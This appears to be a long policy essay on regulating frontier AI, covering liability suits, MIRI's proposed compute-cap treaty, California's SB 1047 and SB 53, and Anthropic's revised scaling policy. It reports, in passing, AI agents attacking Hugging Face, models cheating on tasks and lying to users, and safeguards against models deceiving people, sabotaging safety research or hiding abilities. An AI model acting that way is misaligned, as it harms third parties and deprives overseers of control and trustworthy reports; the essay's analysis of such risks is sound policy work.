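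These suits show that liability law can be used before a catastrophe. A court can order a company to stop, and state officials can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. But a judge who ordered OpenAI to stop testing until it had "adequate" safeguards would have to decide what was adequate. Requiring a company to prove that its model is aligned has the same problem as the licensing bills, because there is no test for alignment. The judge would also have less technical help than a permit office, and judges in different states might disagree.

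The legal theories are also an imperfect fit for the danger. A company can release dangerous models and still avoid a charge of deception by admitting that they are dangerous. Public nuisance, which traditionally covered blocked roads and polluted rivers, has a mixed record against companies. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

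### Causation, open models and slow courts

Even under strict liability, claimants have to prove that the model caused the harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the terrorist was to blame, or that he would have found the same information in a library. Courts can reject the first defense when the risk of that crime is what made the model dangerous. The second is harder to answer, and may be true for weaker models. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep records of the conversation, which would help a court decide. The causal link is usually clearer when a model acts on its own. In its reply to California, OpenAI reportedly did not deny that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

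With an open-weight model, the developer has no such records, and the harm may come from a version that someone else has altered. Holding whoever altered the model liable is reasonable if it was a bank, but does little good if it was a criminal with no money. The law could instead hold the original developer responsible for changes it should have foreseen. Publishing a dangerous model would then be very expensive, while publishing a harmless one would cost little, and no official would have to decide which models were dangerous. This would work best against rich American companies, since a foreign developer with no American assets could mostly ignore the judgment.

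Courts are also slow. A major tort case can take five years, during which a developer might release a dozen models. Weil replies that companies respond to what they expect to pay, so he wants governments to announce credibly, before the first case arises, that strict liability and punitive damages will apply. That might influence an established company that answers to shareholders, but it would have less effect on founders who believe that AI will transform the economy within two years, or that their company will fail if a rival gets there first. Insurance would affect them sooner, because they would have to buy it before starting.

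Liability works worst for the disasters its advocates fear most. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so courts would have to impose the whole penalty beforehand, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. Suppose a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, close to the figures that American agencies use. The expected harm would be $80 billion. If the release also had a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages for that accident would have to be $8 trillion. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million, the damages would be $800 billion. Either award would probably bankrupt the developer, and experts disagree about such chances by much more than a factor of ten.

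Under Weil's scheme, regulators would not need to know the right precautions, but a judge and jury would need to know the size of the danger, which may be harder. In his 2024 paper, he acknowledged that suing after the harm has limits and considered what other policies might make up for them. His case for strict liability is strongest for disasters costing up to tens of billions of dollars, which a large company and its insurers could pay for. For anything much larger, van der Merwe and his colleagues are probably right that liability cannot be the main protection.

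## The case for limits on computing power

Licensing can work only if some developers know how to make their models safe and examiners can tell which ones have succeeded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks neither condition will hold for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, says that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If this is right, safety frameworks would describe precautions that don't work and an honest examiner would refuse every application, so governments might as well forbid attempts to build superintelligence.

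Supporters of limits point to smaller failures in current models. Users can still get around a model's safeguards with carefully written prompts, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. If companies cannot fix these faults now, they may not be able to fix worse ones in a system much cleverer than its developers. These failures are good evidence that current training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how long it would take to find better ones.

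MIRI's *Summary* (2026) called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone built superintelligence with present methods. The argument would hold at a much lower probability, because Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. But he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger, while MIRI wants governments to be ready to wait for decades.

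MIRI would rather limit what models can do than the computing power used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control the computers that could run it as well as the ones that could train another.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

Governments might be able to enforce a cap because frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Miotti (2023), who went on to lead ControlAI, proposed a global ban on training above 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. MIRI's draft uses the same limit and adds most of the provisions for implementing it.

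| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The last rule covers models that have already been released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can withdraw published weights, but governments could limit how much further anyone trains these models.

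The draft measures hardware against the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Suppose a Canadian university owns 64 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, Canada would have to move them to a declared facility and register their location and serial numbers. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. To train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the university would first have to submit its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code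 used only techniques on an approved list. The run would take about 18 days at half the chips' top speed, and officials could pause it if the model began to show worrying abilities.

The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, and either could veto its decisions. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries outside the agreement, and might go further to disrupt a project heading toward superintelligence.

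Countries have agreed before to numerical limits below what they already had. The naval treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Limits on computing power would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count ships from a distance but can't tell what a chip is doing that way. MIRI would begin by placing people in the data centers. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) instead describes designs that build the limit into the chips, which could restrict the size of a training run under rules that several countries had agreed on.

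ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes that countries first adopt laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These would include licenses for models above a certain size and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undermining the restrictions. In the last phase, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. ControlAI's summary of the plan sets no FLOP ceiling.

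One critic thought the ban on AI improving AI would add little protection and be too unpopular to enact. ControlAI replied that the ban would not affect most ordinary software, because it applied only to AI systems found by mathematical optimization and not to code that people write. One reader pointed out that this would still cover nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. The reader seems to be right, so the ban would be expensive for companies that already use such systems to write code.

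Some advocates would set the ceiling much higher. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gave 10^27 FLOP as an example, a thousand times MIRI's figure. He also proposed limiting how fast a finished model could run, to 10^20 FLOP per second. This would restrict the computing power a model uses while answering, which MIRI's ceiling on training does not cover. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it has more computing power at that stage.

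### How efficiency gains erode a ceiling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. MIRI's ceiling is a twentieth of that, a tenth of the threshold at which Anthropic's 2026 framework would apply, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A gap of size G closes in ln G ÷ ln r years, where r is the annual gain. At the historical rate, a twentyfold gap would close in about 2.7 years. If AI systems sped up the research and the gains reached 6× a year, it would close in about 1.7 years.

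| What the gains would make possible | Gap | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10^24 FLOP model matches the original GPT-4 | 20× | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| A 10^24 FLOP model matches one that takes 10^26 FLOP today | 100× | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One H100 does the work of 16 | 16× | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at the slower rate a developer could have matched it under the ceiling by about the end of 2025, just after MIRI published its draft. The ceiling is therefore less severe than raw FLOP comparisons suggest. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

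The last row presents the biggest problem for a cap. To keep the same protection, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to start extending monitoring to ordinary computers, which MIRI doubts anyone could do and does not think anyone should.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would reduce a twentyfold gap to less than threefold, perhaps without warning. Existing laws also face this problem, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal commentary, warned that their thresholds may not be sustainable. The problem is more serious for a cap, because an outdated cap permits what it was meant to prevent, whereas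 a disclosure law with an outdated threshold only misses some models.

As algorithms improve, a ceiling on computing power has to keep falling, or governments have to slow the research behind those improvements. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to keep pace. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. Since council decisions need consensus, either Washington or Beijing could block a lasting cut, leaving the cap less effective as algorithms improved. A schedule of automatic cuts, which both would have to agree to suspend, would be safer.

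MIRI also wants to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade inspection, for example by training a model across many scattered chips. It thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up, examined how to verify such a ban but deliberately left open which research it should cover. That may be the hardest question, because research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train often does the same for harmless ones. Interviews will also reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

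### Demands for a ban and demands for the means to slow down

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the best-known call for a ban, a one-sentence statement demanding "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It doesn't specify a limit in FLOP. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The institute announced that more than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the release, and tens of thousands had signed by the end of the year.

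The institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. A scientist who signed the new statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a ban instead. The proposed ban has no end date, and the statement does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

AI company employees made a more limited request on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. By August 2, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Signatories included Amodei and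 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted a way to slow down if that ever became necessary. Mowshowitz supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and emphasized that it did not ask anyone to change pace now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman came close to the same view after the attack, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The dilemma in the title is that all the companies might be better off slowing down, but each gains by carrying on whatever the others do.

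Both demands would require much of the same infrastructure for finding the chips and checking how people use them. MIRI's plan has a staged version that begins with transparency and builds trust between countries before any ban. But the statement's signatories want superintelligence forbidden until someone makes the case for it. The letter would leave development legal until governments decided to use their new tools, so a chief executive can sign it without accepting any limit. Amodei's signature is consistent with his later call to pace frontier development, and he still opposes a pause.

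### Enforcement

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan that depends on inspectors finding nearly every chip. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast. Large data centers are hard to hide, and manufacturers' customer records would help trace the rest. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that the group estimates the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would move its chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors could inspect. The technology to monitor the sites would take another year or two to prepare.

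The 1.5% remaining under the group's estimate comes to 15,000 chips for every million H100s in the world. If a government gathered those in one place and ran them at half speed, it could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about a month. It would need a building, a large power supply and staff who kept quiet, so others might well find out. But the world probably has many millions of such chips, so a determined government would still have plenty of hardware.

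Nuclear treaties are only a partly reassuring precedent for a cap on computing power. Most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty, and North Korea left it. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so a cap would have to work better than the nuclear treaties have. Its advocates can reply that a cap that delays most attempts to build a superintelligence buys time for safety research, even if it eventually fails.

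### China

A cap on American companies alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They concede that their plan would give up America's lead, which Amodei wants to protect with export controls even during a slowdown.

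The American lead also gives China a reason to agree to a freeze, which would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. That incentive could weaken once China makes enough advanced chips of its own. Chinese local officials might shield a prized AI company from national inspectors, as some have done for polluting factories. Shielding a company would be harder with American inspectors inside Chinese data centers, if Beijing let them in. Chinese inspectors would have the same access in the United States.

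Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

### Concentrated power

A cap on computing power would give governments new powers to watch researchers and decide who may use large computers, and two governments would have most of that authority. MIRI accepts that they could abuse it, but argues that without a ban, one to ten people, probably at a private company, might control an obedient superintelligence.

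MIRI's case for limits on computing power is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is decades away, the surveillance would begin decades before the danger it is meant to prevent. MIRI suggests narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but its draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, something a court would normally want evidence for.

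### Lost benefits

In *The Architecture of the Threshold*, Baxter raised the possibility that delay is itself harmful, because superintelligence might cure diseases and end scarcity. MIRI would keep existing models in use and allow exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars, but it admits that people would lose some benefits.

A rough calculation suggests that the value of delay depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths at once, and waiting 20 years would remove all the danger, 1.2 billion people would die because of the delay. That equals the expected deaths from a 15% chance of killing 8 billion people. With a 10% chance of extinction, a delay of up to about 13 years would be worthwhile. Both assumptions are extreme, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later. Counting them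 would justify a long delay at a much lower risk.

A shorter delay might be enough if AI systems could do the safety research themselves, which Anthropic is trying to achieve. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work. Early systems might not be capable enough to solve the safety problem, and more capable ones would be dangerous to build before it was solved. Systems in between may be useful, but researchers would have to recognize when they had reached that range while their companies were competing to build more capable ones.

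## Whether the law should act before harm: California's SB 1047

A cap on computing power would stop a developer before it built a dangerous model. In 2024 Anthropic objected to a much milder measure in California's SB 1047, which would have let the state penalize a developer for unsafe conduct that had not yet hurt anyone.

Anthropic and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, both opposed waiting for a catastrophe before passing a law. Wiener complained of a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. But they disagreed about what the law should do. Wiener wanted officials to enforce safety duties from the start, while Anthropic wanted them mainly to make companies publish their safety plans and be honest about them. Under Anthropic's approach, courts would judge the quality of a plan only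 after a catastrophe.

### What the bill required

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write and promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Tallinn's money supported the first two, mainly the Action Fund. It is less clear who paid for the third group's work on the bill. In the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, presented SB 1047 as a check on Big Tech, so concern about AI catastrophe was probably not the only motive behind the bill.

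The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) exempted a developer from most duties if it determined, before training, that its model would not have a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee removed this exemption in June. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), by July the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. This computing threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had needed.

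Suppose a company planned to spend $200 million on computing to train a model. The June version would require the company, before training, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol would have to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. The company would then have to test the finished model, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

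A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance, accredit the auditors and receive reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If the company broke the law, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for a later violation. If only computing costs counted, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The attorney general could seek these penalties without showing that the violation had hurt anyone, but a court order to shut down or delete a model would require harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

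The committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime, and no official would have had to approve a model. But the auditor's certificate came fairly close to approval, because an auditor could have held up a release by refusing to issue the certificate. The final bill dropped the certificate and required annual audits starting in 2026.

### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. It accepted what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers of the largest models should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have an incentive to make it work. It also agreed that companies would not manage catastrophic risks well enough without regulation.

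Anthropic's main objection was to standards that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably have at least as much trouble, and might require measures that did little to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill. It thought the Division's vague mandate might also let officials with a political agenda harm start-ups and independent developers.

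Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would decide what to put in its protocol. If the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had set off the disaster. Anthropic argued that courts do not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist using its machine to plan an attack, because the maker cannot prevent it, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. The proposal would have made it harder for developers to put all the blame on their users, so Anthropic was not simply asking for a weaker bill.

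It also left the attorney general some power to act early, by suing a company that failed to publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic had practical reasons for some of its smaller requests. It thought a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them. It worried that whistleblower rules for contractors might cover even food vendors. It also noticed that one could read the bill as forbidding outside testers to examine a model until someone had tested it.

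### What the legislature accepted

The table compares the letter with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Main penalties require harm or an imminent threat; court orders do not | Partly |
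| Courts consider the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | One of four listed factors | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but a nine-member board and the Government Operations Agency oversee guidance and audit rules | Partly |
| Let an agency raise the threshold for coverage | The agency updates the compute thresholds every year, up or down | Partly |
| Remove rules on public price lists | No such rules | Yes |
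| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Checks remain | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol, and leave out contractors | Protects reports of unreasonable risk even if the company has broken no law, and covers contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | No |
| Remove references to perjury | A signed statement, with no mention of perjury | Yes |
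| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Developers publish it, and the attorney general can see the full version | Mostly |
| Relax the demand for reproducible tests | Developers record tests in enough detail to repeat them, when reasonably possible | Partly |
| Allow outside testing of untested models | Exempts "reasonable evaluation" | Yes |
| Store dangerous model weights securely instead of deleting them | No mention of either; courts can order any appropriate relief | Partly |
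| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm and exempt military uses | Catch-all remains; narrow exemption for conflicting federal contracts | Mostly no |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new if fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Partly |

Other companies wanted changes too, so a "yes" in the table does not prove that Anthropic was responsible.

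The final bill restricted penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalize a company that published no protocol or lied about following it. Under the final bill, the attorney general could get a court order against such a company but could not seek the main civil penalty unless the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. SB 53 later made these violations punishable even if they caused no harm.

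The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it kept the attorney general's power to ask a judge to enforce that duty before an accident. The ban on unreasonably dangerous models also covered use inside the company. A developer could train and evaluate such a model but could not use it to write the company's own software.

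The fine-tuning rule shows how hard even basic definitions were to write. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and the bill had to specify when responsibility for the result passed to whoever did it. The committee noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change a model's behavior. Yet for a model just above the bill's threshold, the original developer remained responsible until somebody else had used almost a third as much computing power as the original training. This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that lawmakers would get technical details wrong, but the committee itself found the problem and responded by letting an agency change the fine-tuning threshold.

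### The letter to Newsom

In an August 21 letter to the governor, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. Some developers still had no safety protocol, and nothing stopped those that had one from misleading the public about their test results. The bill would change both, and Anthropic thought it could bear the cost of complying.

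Amodei had two main doubts about the bill. It required auditors to check whether a company had taken reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency, and he feared that these audits might bring back the state standards Anthropic had opposed. He also disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He thought both burdens manageable if officials used their powers with restraint.

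He did not say that Anthropic supported the bill or ask Newsom to sign it. *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Waters, 2024) still reported that the company had announced its support, so the letter helped the bill somewhat without endorsing it.

### The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill

Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that legislators had followed Anthropic's advice and that this would give the state less power over AI companies. Critics complain that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to get lawmakers to remove penalties that could apply before harm occurred, and then would not plainly endorse the bill it had helped to change. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill at the time.

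Anthropic did not break a promise, because it had warned in July that it might not support the bill if legislators adopted only some of its changes. But it had won substantial changes, and if it believed its own assessment of the bill, it had little to lose by clearly asking the governor to sign. Its caution is easier to defend as an honest statement of doubt than as a way to get the bill enacted.

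Wiener told Zeff that the amendments were "very reasonable" and that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. He was at least partly right on substance. Public price lists, for example, had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes, and Anthropic's liability clause gave companies a reason to write better protocols.

There is less evidence that the amendments improved the bill's chances. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate then approved it 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Opposition had grown over the summer, so the votes might have been closer without the changes. But several California Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill, including Ro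 Khanna, who proposed a much stricter federal law two years later.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he accepted that a law for California alone might be justified.

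Newsom objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He thought a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when used for basic tasks. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and to be based on evidence about how AI was developing.

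The first objection has become stronger as developers have learned to do more with less computing power. The second does not fit general-purpose models well, because the same model can write a recipe and help with a pathogen, and its developer releases both abilities together. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also begins at 10^26 FLOP, so he seems to have objected less to a size threshold when it triggered lighter duties.

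Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. But Newsom had not rejected enforcement before harm, and in explaining his veto he did not mention the audits or court orders that worried Anthropic. The concessions Anthropic won had therefore done little to meet his objections.

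### When punishment after harm is enough

Deterrence works fairly well when a company knows more than the government about a danger, takes it seriously and can pay for the damage. A ladder maker, for example, has sold thousands of ladders and knows how often they break. It can buy insurance, and it will improve the design if that costs less than the lawsuits. AI could cause harms too large for a company to pay for, which is a serious problem, but deterrence can fail even when the company has plenty of money.

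Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, all of which the developer could pay, and a $20 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so the developer should take the precaution. But if its chief executive thinks the chance is only 0.1%, the company expects to pay $10 million in damages and skips the precaution. Even a credible threat of damages fails here because the executive underestimates the risk.

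Anthropic saw this freedom as an advantage, writing that honest skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But other people would bear most of the risk. This is a serious flaw in the July proposal, because the companies that most need pressure to take precautions are the ones that don't believe in the danger.

For similar reasons, governments punish drunk driving before anyone gets hurt. Drunk drivers overestimate their skill, and a lawsuit cannot undo a death. Police can enforce the rule fairly because they can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, and drivers know the limit. AI has no equivalent measurement, which is the best point in Anthropic's favor. A judge deciding whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" might have little to go on except conflicting expert opinions.

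The lack of a measurement is a weaker objection to some of the other duties. Even without agreement on how likely a catastrophe is, an official can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it can shut its model down, and whether a hired hacker can steal the weights. Anthropic's later complaint that SB 1047 was too prescriptive fits the early drafts better than the final bill. By August 2024, the bill left most of the protocol's contents to the company, and the state's guidance on them was not binding.

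The lack of established best practices would also be a problem after a catastrophe, because under Anthropic's plan a court would compare the company's protocol with them. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies experimented, but said they did not yet exist, and a disaster might come first. Still, a court would know what had gone wrong and could ask whether a sensible company would have prevented it, whereas a regulator has to guess at every possible failure in advance.

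Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes depends on someone warning the state. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model gives good instructions for making a pathogen, and that the company's protocol never required a test for this. The company has followed its protocol and made no false statements. Under the July proposal, the engineer could have told the attorney general, but the bill's whistleblower section would have protected only reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol. The company would have had to report safety incidents, but a worrying test result might not have counted as one. The final bill protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk. Without that protection, the attorney general might have learned of the danger too late to use the exception.

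The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides a test case. Anthropic's liability clause would have applied only if the attack caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Otherwise, the state could have sued only if OpenAI had ignored its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the final SB 1047, California could have asked a court to enforce the duty of reasonable care, and could have sought a penalty if a violation had damaged property. It would still have had to prove that OpenAI's carelessness created an unreasonable risk of something much worse than this attack. Without SB 1047, the state sued under public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which give developers even less guidance on how to test their models.

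Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic was willing to let an agency act on an independent evaluator's warning before anyone had been hurt. This suggests its objection in 2024 was mostly about timing. But best practices had not matured as much as Amodei had hoped, and Anthropic still saw a shortage of qualified evaluators.

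## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

SB 53 gave California much of what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047. A disclosure law like SB 53 might make developers safer directly, because outsiders can catch a company breaking its commitments. It might also work indirectly, by revealing a problem that leads lawmakers to pass a stricter law. Events since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 provide some evidence on both.

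### The first months of SB 53

In the law's opening findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily and objected only that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk of AI sabotage or loss of control. The company described it as largely an evolution of what it had done since 2023, so the framework is poor evidence that the law changed Anthropic's behavior. The main change was that breaking the framework could now cost the company money.

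In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That same week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the rating was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. But OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

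OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

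The Midas Project was right that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release, when it could have done so easily. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. An honest misreading might therefore protect OpenAI against the first charge but not the second. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and as of mid-November California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53.

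Because OpenAI published both its promises and its safety report, a small nonprofit could compare them within days of the release. But the model stayed on sale, and the company interpreted its own rule. The dispute also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a company is less likely to be fined for breaking a vague promise than a precise one.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

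A company can also change its promises. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under version 3.0, adopted on February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

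Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic also found that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the security measures it had planned for later models looked too hard for one company to achieve alone. The new policy relies more on publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

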